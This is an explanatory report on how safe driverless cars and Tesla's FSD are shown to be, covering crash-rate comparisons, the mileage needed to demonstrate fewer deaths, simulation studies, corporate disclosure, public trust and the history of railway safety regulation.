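An early study of San Francisco, *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024), found that Waymo's cars crashed less often than human ride-hailing drivers, while Cruise's crashed considerably more often. Waymo's results therefore may not apply to other companies. Neither rate was precise, because Waymo had driven only about a million miles and Cruise about three-quarters of a million, but combining the two companies' data would have hidden the difference between them.

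Jang included companies that don't publish their mileage by looking at the types of crash their cars have instead of how often they crash. In serious rear-end crashes, human drivers are as likely to hit the car in front as to be hit from behind. Driverless cars hit the car in front only about 12 times for every 100 times they were hit from behind. Without Waymo, the figure was 14, with a plausible range of 0 to 45. Other companies' cars may therefore also be good at not hitting the car in front, but this ratio doesn't measure how often they crash overall.

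### Tesla's safety reports

Tesla publishes figures for Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, which is driver assistance despite its name. It reports the average distance between "major collisions", which are roughly those severe enough to deploy an airbag. Basenor's *Tesla FSD Safety Data* gives the figures for the year to February 2026:

| Who was driving | Miles per major collision | Compared with Tesla's US average |
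|---|---|---|
| FSD with a human supervising | 5.30 million | 8 times as far |
| A human in a Tesla with active safety features | 2.18 million | 3.3 times as far |
| A human in a Tesla without them | 0.86 million | 1.3 times as far |
| The average US driver | 0.66 million | |

**The definition of a crash.** Tesla compares its own airbag crashes with federal data on crashes in which a vehicle needed a tow, many of which are too mild to set off an airbag. Tesla says it chose those data because they most closely match how it tracks major collisions, but Reuters (2026) found that the same federal source also records airbag deployments. Marco Benedetti, a researcher at the University of Michigan, used those records to check an earlier Tesla claim that cars using FSD or Autopilot travelled ten times as far between crashes as the average driver. Counting only airbag crashes for both groups, he found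 that the Teslas travelled about three times as far.

FSD drove nearly two-thirds of its 2025 miles on highways, where crashes are rarer. In an invented example, every car has 0.2 major crashes per million miles on highways and 0.6 on city streets. People who do 35% of their driving on highways average 0.46, while cars using driver assistance that do 65% of their driving on highways average 0.34. The cars with driver assistance seem 26% safer, even though both groups are equally safe on each type of road.

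Tesla publishes separate US averages for highways and other roads, but it estimates them from the share of crashes that its own manually driven cars have on each type of road. Those averages are therefore not independent evidence about other drivers.

FSD's crash rate measures the software and a human driver working together. If the driver takes over in time, the software's mistake doesn't cause a crash. Drivers can also switch the system off when a situation looks difficult and do the hardest driving themselves. A low crash rate with supervision therefore doesn't show that the same software would be safe in a robotaxi.

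The average Tesla is 4.1 years old, compared with 12.8 years for the average American vehicle, according to Reuters. Comparing their crash rates therefore sets newer cars against older ones. Waymo's main comparison has the same flaw, but the Swiss Re study tested how much the age difference mattered.

Tesla counts a crash against FSD if the system was on within five seconds of it, while the Standing General Order uses 30 seconds. According to a letter from two US senators, published by Senator Markey's office (2026), Tesla may receive no data if a severe crash destroys the car's communications. Its count could therefore be missing some of the worst crashes.

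Tesla's *Article 39*, a submission to European regulators, provides better evidence than the company's comparison with the average driver. It compares FSD with people driving Teslas that have active safety features, separately for each class of road. FSD had 69% fewer major collisions on main city roads, 50% fewer on the smaller roads that feed them and 40% fewer on local streets. This comparison controls for the age of the cars, the definition of a crash and much of the difference in roads.

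Tesla acknowledges that the comparison doesn't account for weather, traffic, time of day or the difficulty of the driving. Drivers might use FSD mostly on clear afternoons and drive themselves through snow. The results are a reason to think that FSD with an attentive driver may be safer than the driver alone, but they can't show how much of the difference FSD causes.

Tesla also reports in miles per crash, which makes improvements hard to compare. An increase of 250,000 miles per crash halves the crash rate if the starting figure is 250,000, but cuts it by only a quarter if the starting figure is 750,000.

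Its robotaxis had driven about a million miles without a safety monitor by early September 2026. At the rate in the IIHS study, human drivers would have about four police-reportable crashes over that distance, too few for a precise comparison.

### Harm that crash counts leave out

A driverless car can hurt people without hitting anything. The Verge Today (2026) reported that a Waymo blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin in early March 2026. Such delays rarely appear in the federal data, so they are missing from Waymo's safety figures. If a patient died because an ambulance arrived late, the death would not count as a crash.

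A related worry is that self-driving cars stop unexpectedly in the road. Waymo responds that its comparison includes any crash in which another vehicle hits a stopped Waymo. But the comparison leaves out crashes in which a driver swerves around a stopped Waymo and hits someone else, because nothing touched Waymo's car.

Crash rates also leave out dangerous traffic violations that don't cause a crash. Waymo recalled 3,067 robotaxis in December 2025 because its software could let them pass stopped school buses, according to Northeastern Global News' *How safe are self-driving cars really?* (2025). Passing a stopped school bus puts children at risk even if the car doesn't hit anyone.

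The senators asked NHTSA to make companies report blocked emergency vehicles, unplanned stops and traffic violations, along with their mileage. Those reports would show whether a company was improving and how it compared with its rivals. Comparing a company with human drivers would be much harder, because there is no similar national record of how often people delay an ambulance or drive past a stopped school bus.

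## How many miles it takes to show fewer deaths

Deaths are the outcome people fear most, but the hardest to measure because fatal crashes are so rare. Even Waymo's 271.3 million driverless miles may include too few fatal crashes for a meaningful comparison with human drivers.

### Miles without a death

*Driving to Safety*, a RAND report (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), calculates how far a fleet would have to drive to show that its death rate is lower than human drivers'. The simplest case is a fleet that has not killed anyone.

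Suppose the chance of a death in any one mile is F. The chance of driving that mile without a death is 1 − F, and the chance of driving n miles without one is (1 − F)ⁿ. If a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have less than a 5% chance of getting that far without a death, then doing so is good evidence that the fleet is safer. For a confidence level C, such as 95%, the fleet reaches that point when:

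(1 − F)ⁿ = 1 − C

Taking logarithms gives n = ln(1 − C) ÷ ln(1 − F). Because F is tiny, ln(1 − F) is almost exactly −F, so:

miles needed = −ln(1 − C) ÷ F

Kalra and Paddock used the US rate for 2013, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. At 95% confidence, −ln(0.05) is about 3, so:

3 ÷ 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

The fleet has to drive far enough for human drivers to have had about three deaths, and have none itself.

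A single death raises the number of miles required, because a fleet as dangerous as human drivers is more likely to have at most one death than none. The chance of at most one death falls below 5% after about 435 million miles, over which human drivers would average 4.7 deaths. If the fleet has two deaths, it needs about 578 million miles.

Kalra and Paddock calculated that 100 test cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles. They concluded that companies could not prove their cars safe by test-driving them before release. Waymo now covers that distance in less than a year and a half, but it does so by running a taxi service, so the public bears the risk while Waymo gathers the evidence.

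The formula ignores everything about the cars except their mileage. A researcher who revisited the problem with colleagues argues in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 post on a mailing list, that people should combine the mileage with the confidence they already had in the design. For example, suppose a fleet is either as dangerous as human drivers or five times as safe, and it drives 275 million miles without a death. Someone who had thought the two equally likely should now see about an 8% chance that the fleet is as dangerous as human drivers, while someone who had put that chance at 10% should now put it at 1%. Strong claims are still hard to prove this way, because the result depends heavily on the initial estimate.

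### Small improvements

A fleet that is only slightly safer than human drivers needs far more miles to show it, because chance alone can easily produce a small difference. Over 5 billion miles, human drivers would have about 54 deaths and a fleet 20% safer would have about 43. A count of that size typically varies by six or seven either way through luck, so the fleet would have only a 50% chance of passing Kalra and Paddock's test. It would need 11 billion miles for an 80% chance. A fleet 5% safer would need 215 billion, about 7% of all the driving Americans do in a year.

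Even these figures are optimistic, because they are based on an exact, fixed death rate for human driving. That rate fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013.

RAND has proposed allowing automated cars once they are 10% safer than the average driver. By the same formula, confirming a 10% improvement from deaths alone would take about 51 billion miles, or roughly 250 years at Waymo's present pace. A regulator who adopted that standard would have to measure safety by something other than deaths.

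### Tesla's 130 million miles

When the first Autopilot death became public on June 30, 2016, Tesla said it was the first in just over 130 million miles of driving with Autopilot on, compared with one death every 94 million miles for all US vehicles. Fortune's *Regulators examine a fatal crash with Tesla's Autopilot* (2016) quoted the claim the same day. CleanTechnica's *1st Tesla Autopilot Fatality … After 130 Million Miles* (2016) printed the full statement, along with one observer's objection that this was "not enough data to allow a meaningful statement".

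One death in 130 million miles was too little data to show that Tesla's Autopilot was safer than the average US vehicle. Autopilot's rate was 0.77 deaths per 100 million miles, compared with 1.06 nationally, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.02 to 4.3. Its true rate could have been anywhere from about one-fiftieth of the national rate to four times the national rate. A second death the next day would have doubled Tesla's rate to 1.5, well above the national rate. Tesla would have needed about 446 million miles with only one death to show that Autopilot's rate was lower.

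More miles would not have made the comparison fair, either. A human supervised Autopilot, and the national figure includes motorcycles, which have about 23 deaths per 100 million miles, according to Kalra and Paddock.

### Waymo's fatal crashes

Waymo has driven twice as far as Tesla had then, with no human supervisor in the car. Over the same distance, human drivers would have been involved in about six fatal crashes at the IIHS study's rate of 0.022 per million miles. That rate is twice the one Kalra and Paddock used, so Waymo needs only about half as many miles as they calculated to show fewer deaths.

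| Fatal crash involvements | Miles needed for 95% confidence | Chance that human drivers would have this many or fewer in 271.3 million miles |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 136 million | 0.3% |
| 1 | 215 million | 2% |
| 2 | 286 million | 6% |
| 3 | 352 million | 15% |

With one fatal crash or none, Waymo would already have shown that its cars are in fewer fatal crashes than human drivers, but with two it would fall just short.

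Waymo doesn't publish its number of fatal crashes, but it reports three crashes with a serious injury or death through June 2026, so at most three were fatal, unless late police reports add more. Humanoid Liability's *Waymo 2025 incident tracker*, a weaker source, dates the first fatal collision involving a fully driverless car to January 2025. If that is correct, and the crash meets Waymo's criteria, the number is between one and three. This doesn't include the Dallas death, which happened after June 2026.

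Waymo was not necessarily at fault in any of these crashes. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag, and found that many involved serious mistakes by other drivers.

Waymo says it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant result on deaths. This is fair, but only barely. At 271.3 million miles, a significant result would require no more than one fatal crash. If Waymo's cars were in 80% fewer fatal crashes than human drivers, they would have about a two-in-three chance of staying within that limit. Researchers usually want at least an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. At 286 million miles, two fatal crashes would be few enough, and the chance would rise to 87%. Waymo probably passed that distance within a month or so of the June cut-off.

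The company plans to report deaths separately once it has enough miles, based on calculations made in advance. Setting the rule beforehand is good practice because a company that checked every quarter and published the first time the result looked good would have several chances to get a good result by luck.

The human rate of fatal crashes is also uncertain, and may be lower on the streets Waymo uses. If it were 0.015 per million miles there, human drivers would have had about four fatal crashes over the same distance, and even one for Waymo would be too many to show that its rate is lower.

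### Serious injuries and airbags

Companies can learn much sooner about outcomes that happen more often. Kalra and Paddock's figures show how much sooner:

| | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| US rate per 100 million miles | 1.09 | 77 | 190 |
| Miles needed with none, to show a rate no higher than this | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Miles needed to show a 20% improvement, with an 80% chance of success | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

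The closest substitute for deaths is Waymo's count of crashes that caused serious injury or death. Human drivers would have had about 58 of these, ten times their expected number of fatal crashes. Waymo had three, which is 95% fewer. But concluding that deaths fell by the same percentage means assuming that a serious crash is no more likely to be fatal when it involves a robotaxi.

Suppose that six of the human drivers' 58 crashes would have been fatal. If all three of Waymo's were fatal, it would still have 95% fewer crashes involving death or serious injury, but only 50% fewer fatal ones. Waymo has good reason to combine the two outcomes, because a technology that turned serious injuries into deaths would look safer if researchers counted only the injuries. The combined figure avoids that mistake, but it can't show whether deaths fell as much as injuries.

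Serious injuries are also rare in any one city. Waymo estimated that typical human drivers would have had about 1.2 crashes with a serious or fatal injury over the first 5.4 million miles its cars drove in Atlanta. At that rate, human drivers would have about a 30% chance of having no such crash over that distance.

Airbag deployments are more common than deaths. Human drivers would have had about 437 crashes in which any vehicle's airbag deployed, compared with Waymo's 80. Using these crashes to estimate deaths requires assuming that the same share of them is fatal for Waymo and for human drivers, and that deaths in crashes without an airbag deployment fall by a similar amount. The second assumption is doubtful, because a car can kill a pedestrian without hitting anything hard enough to set off an airbag. *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes* (Scanlon, Kusano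 and colleagues, 2021) classified 91 fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, by who was involved, and about half were collisions with pedestrians, cyclists or motorcyclists.

The predicted number of fatal crashes also depends on the airbag measure. Waymo reports 82% fewer crashes in which any vehicle's airbag deployed, but 95% fewer in which an airbag deployed in its own car. If human drivers would be expected to have six fatal crashes, Waymo would have about 1.1 with the first reduction and about 0.3 with the second. A true count of one would fit the first prediction better, but the numbers are too small to rule out either.

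### Replaying fatal crashes in Chandler

Waymo also cites simulations as evidence about deaths. Scanlon and colleagues, who all worked for Waymo, started with the 107 fatal crashes recorded in Chandler from 2008 to 2017. They kept 72 after excluding crashes that had missing records, happened on roads with speed limits above 45 mph, or had no suitable vehicle to replace in simulation, such as those in which the only vehicle was a motorcycle.

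An outside engineering firm reconstructed each crash from police records without knowing what the reconstructions were for. The researchers then simulated each crash with Waymo's software in place of one of the original drivers. They timed its approach so that the vehicles would collide if neither reacted, and had the other driver take no evasive action. They ran each simulation five times and kept the worst result.

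| Whom the software replaced | Simulations | Avoided | Less severe | Unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The driver who made the first unexpected move | 52 | 52 | 0 | 0 |
| The driver who had to respond | 39 | 32 | 4 | 3 |

In the three unchanged crashes, another vehicle hit the car from behind. The software avoided all 20 crashes involving pedestrians or cyclists, including nine in which a pedestrian crossed the car's path without the right of way, as Herzberg did.

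The software avoided every crash in the first row by driving normally, for example by staying in its lane and stopping at red lights. That is a benefit, since people die when drivers fail to do these things, but it is a fairly easy test for software designed to obey traffic laws. The second row is a harder test, although 20 of those 32 crashes also required no emergency braking or swerving.

An attentive human might also have avoided many of the Chandler crashes. *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2026) compared Waymo's software with a model of a driver who is unimpaired and watching the road. In 16 conflicts from those crashes, the software reduced the risk of serious injury by 93% and the model driver by 84%. The model driver started each conflict with the software's speed and position, according to Waymo's summary, *Collision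 avoidance effectiveness of an automated driving system*. The comparison therefore isolates the last-moment response, where much of the benefit seems to come from paying attention.

The simulations can predict real deaths only if the reconstructions are accurate and the car's sensors work as well on the road as in the simulation. Scanlon and colleagues used one reconstruction of each crash, assumed typical sensor performance and left out most of the surrounding traffic. Some of the avoided crashes were near misses that a small change could have turned into collisions.

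A more basic limitation is that the study included only crashes that human drivers had, so the simulations can't show how often the software would cause fatal crashes of its own, as Uber's did when it kept relabelling a woman with a bicycle. Waymo's software avoided 84 of the 91 simulated collisions, or 92%. If it prevented the same share of the six fatal crashes expected of human drivers over 271.3 million miles, about 0.5 would remain. But if it also caused one new fatal crash every 50 million miles, that would add 5.4, bringing the total back to about six.

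## Whether published safety figures win trust

Every quarter, Waymo publishes its mileage and compares its crashes with those of human drivers, although no national rule requires it to. One economic theory of why a company would do this predicts that Waymo's rivals will do the same.

### Why a company would publish

The theory comes from several economists, including Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom, who each published a version in 1981. Jin, Luca and Martin explain the reasoning in *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (2015). Customers can't tell silent companies apart, so they treat them all the same. The best of these companies gains by revealing its record. Once it does, the average record of the remaining companies is worse, so the next best has a reason to reveal its own.

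Suppose five robotaxi companies have 90%, 70%, 50%, 30% and 10% fewer crashes than human drivers. If none publishes its figure, a customer who knows this range would guess 50% for each. The two best companies are safer than that guess, so they publish. The other three average 30%, so the company with 50% publishes too. The last two average 20%, so the company with 30% also has a reason to publish. Customers can then work out that the one company that hasn't published is the worst.

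Economists call this process unravelling. It works only if outsiders can check the figures, publishing them is cheap, and customers notice which companies stay silent and assume the worst about them.

### Which companies publish their mileage

American robotaxi companies should have an unusually strong reason to publish their mileage, because they already have to report their crashes. A company with many crashes but a low crash rate looks dangerous until people know how far its cars have driven.

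In practice, when Teoh and colleagues did their study, only Waymo had published enough. The crash counts come from IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) and cover July 2021 to December 2024:

| Company | Police-reportable crashes | Published mileage | Crash rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, driverless | 64 | By city and year | 1.28 per million miles |
| Waymo, supervised | 25 | Not in the same data | Unknown |
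| Cruise | 50 | None or very little | Unknown |
| Zoox | 10 | None or very little | Unknown |
| Others | 10 | None or very little | Unknown |

Zoox's ten crashes could be reassuring or alarming, depending on how many miles its cars drove. Their crash rate would be about a quarter of the human rate in the cities Teoh and colleagues studied if they had driven 10 million miles, but about two and a half times that rate if they had driven one million. Tesla has since announced some mileage totals for its robotaxis, but the largest may include supervised miles.

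According to the theory, customers should assume that all the silent companies have bad records. That assumption may have been right about Cruise, whose cars crashed more often than human ride-hailing drivers in an early study of San Francisco. But a safe company can also have reasons to stay silent. If its fleet is small, one or two unlucky crashes could double its crash rate, so even a good figure would prove little. Jin and colleagues also describe a theory in which a company withholds good news because publishing it would make later silence about bad news harder to explain.

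A company may also not know how its audience will react. A large mileage figure could impress investors but annoy residents who already think there are too many robotaxis on their street. Bond and Zeng (2018) study this kind of uncertainty, which can make silence the safer choice even for a company with a good record. They also cite research in which restaurants with the best hygiene ratings didn't display them, while those with slightly lower ratings did, to stand out from worse ones.

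### Why silence costs companies so little

Jin and colleagues tested the theory on 324 people in a laboratory. In each round, one player, the sender, saw a secret whole number from 1 to 5 and could reveal it or stay silent, but could not lie. The other player, the receiver, then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, while senders earned more when the guess was high. If everyone had reasoned as the theory assumes, senders would have revealed every number except perhaps 1, and receivers would have taken silence to mean 1.

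About 95% of senders with a 4 or 5 revealed it, but most of those with a 2 hid it. Hiding a 2 was the more profitable choice, because receivers tended to guess too high when the number was hidden. Receivers understood that senders hid 1s, but they underestimated how often senders revealed 2s and 3s, so they overestimated the chance that a hidden number was a 2 or 3.

Players learned to be more suspicious only when they found out the true number after every round. By the end of 45 rounds, these players behaved as the theory predicts. Another group was told late in the session how often senders had revealed each number, but this was not enough to make them more suspicious.

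Robotaxi passengers can learn almost nothing from their own rides about which companies are hiding a bad record, because crashes are so rare. At Waymo's reported rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, someone who rode 1,000 miles a year would be in one about every 1,500 years. If the cars were ten times as dangerous, it would still be about every 150 years. A news story saying that most companies don't publish their mileage may not make passengers suspicious either.

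Outsiders also have trouble checking what companies do reveal. Companies can ask NHTSA to keep parts of a crash report secret as confidential business information. Teoh and colleagues found redactions in nearly all the crash descriptions they read, and some descriptions were missing entirely. A reader can't tell whether a company is protecting a trade secret or hiding a mistake. Teoh and colleagues want NHTSA to give companies more guidance on redactions and ban them from redacting whole descriptions.

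Companies can also choose the measure that makes them look safest. Developers measure safety in different ways, and there is no clear agreement on which is best, according to *Can Automated Vehicles Prove Themselves to Be Safe?* in *Issues in Science and Technology*. Tesla reports miles per major collision for cars with a human supervisor, while Waymo reports percentage reductions in crashes for cars without one, so customers can't use the figures to compare the two companies.

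Legal requirements seem to get companies to disclose more safety data than the fear of looking bad does. IIHS thinks robotaxi companies report qualifying crashes more completely than ordinary drivers do, because breaking the rules would put their business at risk. Cruise's false report shows that companies don't always comply. Still, every major operator has filed the crash reports the law requires, while only one has voluntarily published usable mileage data.

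### Crash statistics and crash stories

A company's good safety figures may not change anyone's mind. There is little direct evidence on this, and most of it comes from studies that used invented crashes or hypothetical messages.

Wong (2019), in *Who Has The Right of Way, Autonomous Vehicles or Drivers?*, came close to comparing the effect of statistics with that of a story. She gave 600 drivers (400 British and 200 from Hong Kong) one of two invented news reports about an automated car that had killed a pedestrian. One described the victim and what happened before, during and after the crash. The other described the car's technology and gave figures for how far accidents and deaths had fallen since such cars came into use. The drivers then rated how safe they thought automated cars were on a five-point scale.

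Participants who read about the victim gave an average rating of 2.72, compared with 2.90 for those who read the statistics. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.021) but small, accounting for about 1% of the variation between participants. Both averages were below the midpoint of 3, so even those who read the favourable statistics leaned towards thinking the cars unsafe.

It is unclear whether the statistics reassured people or the details about the victim alarmed them, because no group read about the crash without one or the other. The report about the victim also ended by mentioning that accidents had fallen, which probably made the difference between the groups smaller.

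Anania, Rice and colleagues (2018), in *The effects of positive and negative information on consumers' willingness to ride*, found that people were more willing to ride in a driverless vehicle after hearing something positive about it and less willing after hearing something negative. In a second study, the size of the effect differed between Americans and Indians. Information can therefore change attitudes, at least briefly, but positive information includes much more than crash statistics.

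A safety figure may also persuade people to accept a risk without making them feel safe or judge a crash more leniently. South Korean participants in a study by Liu and colleagues still dreaded a self-driving taxi after reading that it was safer than the average driver. In a study by Rachlinski and Wistrich, judges were harsher on self-driving taxis even though they knew the accident rates were similar.

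Trust may determine whether information has any effect. Washington State University's *Trust, more than knowledge, critical for acceptance of fully autonomous vehicles* (2024) reports on a survey study, led by Kathryn Robinson-Tay, in which people who knew more about automated vehicles did not see them as less risky unless they also trusted them. Because this was a survey, it can't show whether trust or knowledge came first, since people who already trust the cars may read more about them.

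### Who the figures come from

The best evidence on how different sources influence people's views of safety is a RAND survey of 2,203 American adults from April 2020. *Age Differences in the Influence of the Source and Content* (Best, Fraade-Blanar and Blumenthal, 2026) analyses the results. Each participant saw 20 scenarios showing verdicts on automated vehicles from eight sources. The verdicts ranged from two red thumbs down to two green thumbs up, and some sources could be marked as providing no information. For example, crash rates might indicate that the vehicles were safe while the federal government said they were not. Participants rated the vehicles' safety from 0 to 100 after each scenario, which let the researchers estimate how much each source influenced them. Participants also ranked the sources by preference.

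An earlier analysis of the same survey, by Blumenthal, in *Approaches to Assessing + Communicating About AV Safety*, gives both orders:

| Place | Influence on safety ratings | Stated preference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Crash rates | Crash rates |
| 2 | State or local government | Safety advocacy groups |
| 3 | Federal government | Federal vehicle requirements |
| 4 | Near-miss rates | Near-miss rates |
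| 5 | Federal vehicle requirements | Federal government |
| 6 | Safety advocacy groups | State or local government |
| 7 | Friends and family | Friends and family |
| 8 | Companies that make the vehicles | Companies that make the vehicles |

State and local government ranked first for influence in the 2026 analysis, so the order of the top sources is uncertain. In both analyses, people gave governments more weight than they said they would, and companies were the source they least preferred. Younger participants responded more strongly than older ones to favourable crash rates and company statements.

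Waymo's figures are a kind of evidence that people found persuasive, but they come from the source people liked least. The survey can't show whether the evidence or its source matters more, because participants weren't told who had calculated the crash rates. Best and colleagues acknowledge that people might trust the same rate more if it came from a government than from a private company. Participants also saw only a thumbs up or thumbs down instead of actual figures, and their average age was 58.

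Uber's self-driving unit paid for the data collection. Best now consults for Waymo and Fraade-Blanar works there, although neither had a connection with it when they did the research. The results are not especially favorable to companies, which makes bias less of a worry.

A good test of whether published safety figures win trust would show people the same crash rate and tell each person, at random, that it came from Waymo, NHTSA or IIHS. It would also need a group that saw no figure, and a second survey some weeks later to check whether any effect lasted.

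### The public response in 2026

The IIHS study gave people an independent figure in July 2026. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* called it a key milestone for earning public trust. Jalopnik's *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint* objected that less than a quarter of the crash data was usable. But leaving out Waymo's minor crashes made the comparison with police records fair.

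Even sympathetic coverage of the safety figures also reports the cars' mistakes. In *Waymo makes case for robotaxi safety citing its data, including in Atlanta*, Turnbull (2026) wrote that the IIHS study lent some support to Waymo's "safety brag", then mentioned reports of Waymos passing stopped school buses and driving into a crime scene and floodwater. These incidents don't contradict the crash figures, but readers may remember them better than the statistics.

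A month after the study, Axios' *Poll* (2026) reported that 58% of Denver voters who hadn't ridden in a robotaxi said they were unlikely to try one, while 32% said they probably would. The poll can't show whether the study had any effect, because many of those voters had probably never heard of it.

Opinion in San Francisco has changed much more. Support for automated vehicles rose from 44% in 2023 to 67% in 2025, and safe driving was the most common reason supporters gave, according to GrowSF's *Everybody loves Waymo* (2025). GrowSF is a local advocacy group that favours the cars, so its polling deserves some caution. Published figures alone also can't explain the change. Cruise left the city in those two years. Many residents also rode in Waymos or saw them drive past every day, and they may have decided the cars were safe without seeing a crash rate.

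### What companies and officials tell the public

Cruise's advertisements in 2023 emphasised how badly humans drive. People who rate their own driving highly can agree with that message and still not want a machine to replace them. Correcting their view of themselves may not help either. In a study by Shariff and colleagues, doing so did not significantly lower the safety standard that participants set for self-driving cars. Cruise later hid what its own car had done to a pedestrian, which gave people a reason to distrust its other safety claims.

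Waymo has focused on its own record, and in 2026 it began to put more emphasis on the number of crashes avoided. In March, it said it was "preventing approximately one serious-injury crash every 8 days". In June, Waymo (2026) wrote that its percentages described a rate, "but what they add up to is people". It estimated that over its lifetime its cars had been in 47 fewer crashes causing serious or fatal injury than human drivers would have been, and 707 fewer causing any injury.

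These counts are easier to grasp than a percentage but less reliable as a measure of safety. The total grows with the fleet, and would keep growing even if the cars became more dangerous, as long as they remained safer than human drivers. "Preventing" is also a stronger claim than "fewer", because Waymo's estimate assumes that people would otherwise have driven every mile its cars drove, yet nearly half of its miles in California carry no passenger.

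If Waymo has 94% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, and that amounts to one fewer every eight days, then human drivers would have had about 1.06 in that time over the same distance and Waymo had 0.06. If only half of Waymo's miles replace human driving, human drivers would have had only 0.53, so Waymo would prevent about 0.47 every eight days, or one every 17 days. Human taxi drivers also cover some miles without passengers, so the true figure is probably between one every eight days and one every 17.

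Jonathan Adkins, chief executive of the Governors Highway Safety Association (GHSA), which represents the states' highway safety offices, used the IIHS result to argue that the public should hold automated vehicles to a standard of "progress, not perfection". In GHSA's *New IIHS Research Finds Waymo Driverless Vehicles Crash Less Often* (2026), he said that people had expected the vehicles to be flawless while accepting more than 36,000 deaths a year from human driving. He said people should judge the vehicles by data from millions of miles rather than overreact to "a single viral video".

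If the RAND survey is right about which sources people trust, this endorsement could build more trust in Waymo than the company's own announcements. Colorado's transport department republished the GHSA statement, so it also reached people through a state government.

But Adkins went further than the evidence. He began with automated vehicles in general, while the study's crash rates covered only Waymo's. Smart Cities Dive reported his remarks alongside a warning from IIHS that the results might not apply to other companies or to places where Waymo had yet to operate. The study also included no fatal automated-vehicle crashes, so it can't show how many of the 36,000 deaths these vehicles would prevent. A single incident can also matter a great deal if it reveals a fault in every car, as the Cruise crash did.

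### Identified victims and statistical lives

Elaine Herzberg's name is well known to people who study self-driving cars. The University of North Carolina slide deck *Fatal AV Crashes in Media* (2023) includes a memorial to her with her dates of birth and death. Nobody could make a similar page for the people robotaxis have saved, because those people can't be identified.

In 1968, the economist Thomas Schelling distinguished the death of a particular person from a statistical death. Waymo had three serious crashes over a mileage in which about 58 were expected. The people hurt in those three crashes can be identified, but the 55 or so avoided crashes are an estimate. Nobody can say where they would have happened or who would have been in them, and the people who avoided serious injury don't know that they did.

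A video of a robotaxi braking for a child who runs into the road comes closest to showing a person who was saved. But it doesn't show that the child would otherwise have been hit, since an attentive human driver might also have stopped in time.

It is unclear how much of the public's reaction to a death this explains. Wong's participants thought the cars were slightly less safe after reading about a victim, but a short article about an invented victim is much less affecting than weeks of news about a real one. Herzberg's death also revealed serious faults in Uber's software, so people had good reasons besides sympathy to pay attention to it.

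A company can also warn people that a death will happen. Tekedra Mawakana, Waymo's co-chief executive, said in October 2025 that she thought society would accept a death caused by a robotaxi. Huang and colleagues' Dutch experiment offers some support for such warnings, since respondents who had read a forecast of deaths from automated cars gave those deaths little extra weight. But these respondents thought the forecast came from an expert, and people may be less receptive to the same warning from a company whose cars could cause the deaths.

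## Railways, early motor cars and airliners

Trains, motor cars and jet airliners all killed people soon after they came into use, and all three became ordinary. People accepted each for different reasons, and public opinion and the death rate often changed at different times, so this history does not show that the public will get used to robotaxi deaths too.

### Huskisson's death and the growth of the railways

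The Liverpool and Manchester Railway, the first to run a scheduled passenger service with locomotives, opened on September 15, 1830. When the trains stopped for water halfway, about 50 dignitaries got out, although railway staff had advised them to stay aboard. One was William Huskisson, a member of parliament for Liverpool and former cabinet minister. He was greeting the prime minister, the Duke of Wellington, when the locomotive Rocket approached on the next track. He tried to climb into the duke's carriage, but its door swung open and left him hanging in Rocket's path. He died that evening.

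Huskisson was not the first person killed by a train. A locomotive had fatally injured a woman on the Stockton and Darlington Railway in 1827, and at least two people had died on the Liverpool line before it opened. His death became news around the world because both he and the occasion were famous.

A coroner's jury met the next morning. Some witnesses blamed Rocket's driver, and nobody remembered seeing the warning flags that the railway was meant to use. The jury still ruled the death accidental and cleared the company's directors and engineers. One passenger wrote in *Blackwood's Edinburgh Magazine* that the accident could not have happened if people had followed the directions printed with their tickets.

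The accident did not put passengers off. Regular service began the next day and carried 6,104 people in its first week. Many people also learned for the first time, from reports of the death, that a journey that used to take most of a day now took less than two hours. Within ten years, Britain had 1,775 miles of railway. The company filled its trains without a safety record to advertise, probably because the benefit was obvious and passengers could believe they would be safe if they stayed in their seats.

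### Railway inspection in Britain

Safety rules came much more slowly. From 1840, railway companies had to report every accident that injured someone to the Board of Trade, a government department, which also appointed inspectors. From 1842, the Board could delay the opening of a new line, but it could not order changes to one already in use. The inspectors used their accident returns to argue for three measures:

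- Interlocking connects points and signals so that a signalman can't give conflicting signals.
- The block system keeps a train out of a section of track until the previous train has left it.
- Continuous automatic brakes work on the whole train and come on by themselves if it breaks in two.

Many companies were reluctant to pay for them. In 1867, eight people died at Walton Junction. An inspector had urged improvements there after a fatal crash five years earlier, but the company had made none. The inspector's colleague William Yolland complained that the only person facing prosecution was a signalman with thirty years' service, although a small sum spent on equipment would have prevented his mistake. Much like Uber's operator in Tempe, the signalman took the blame for a system that other people had designed.

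Inquests often blamed only the last person to make a mistake. When runaway wagons caused a crash that killed 33 people at Abergele in 1868, the inquest blamed railway staff, while the Board of Trade also criticised the company. The *Regulation of Railways Act 1871* let inspectors demand documents and witnesses, and let the Board publish inspectors' reports directly, but it still barred inspectors from interfering in a company's affairs. The Board could also send an expert to help a coroner, and had to publish the expert's report, according to the text in Irish Statute Book's *Regulation of Railways Act, 1871*.

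Some inspectors didn't want more power. Henry Tyler, whose advice the company at Walton Junction had ignored, thought compulsion would blur the companies' responsibility for safety. Inspectors also struggled to judge new designs. In 1849, one refused to approve a new type of viaduct, and the inspectorate gave way after leading engineers objected. The Board later said that inspectors should check structures against established rules and leave responsibility for new designs to the engineers. Regulators of automated cars have a similar problem, because there are few established rules for judging driving software.

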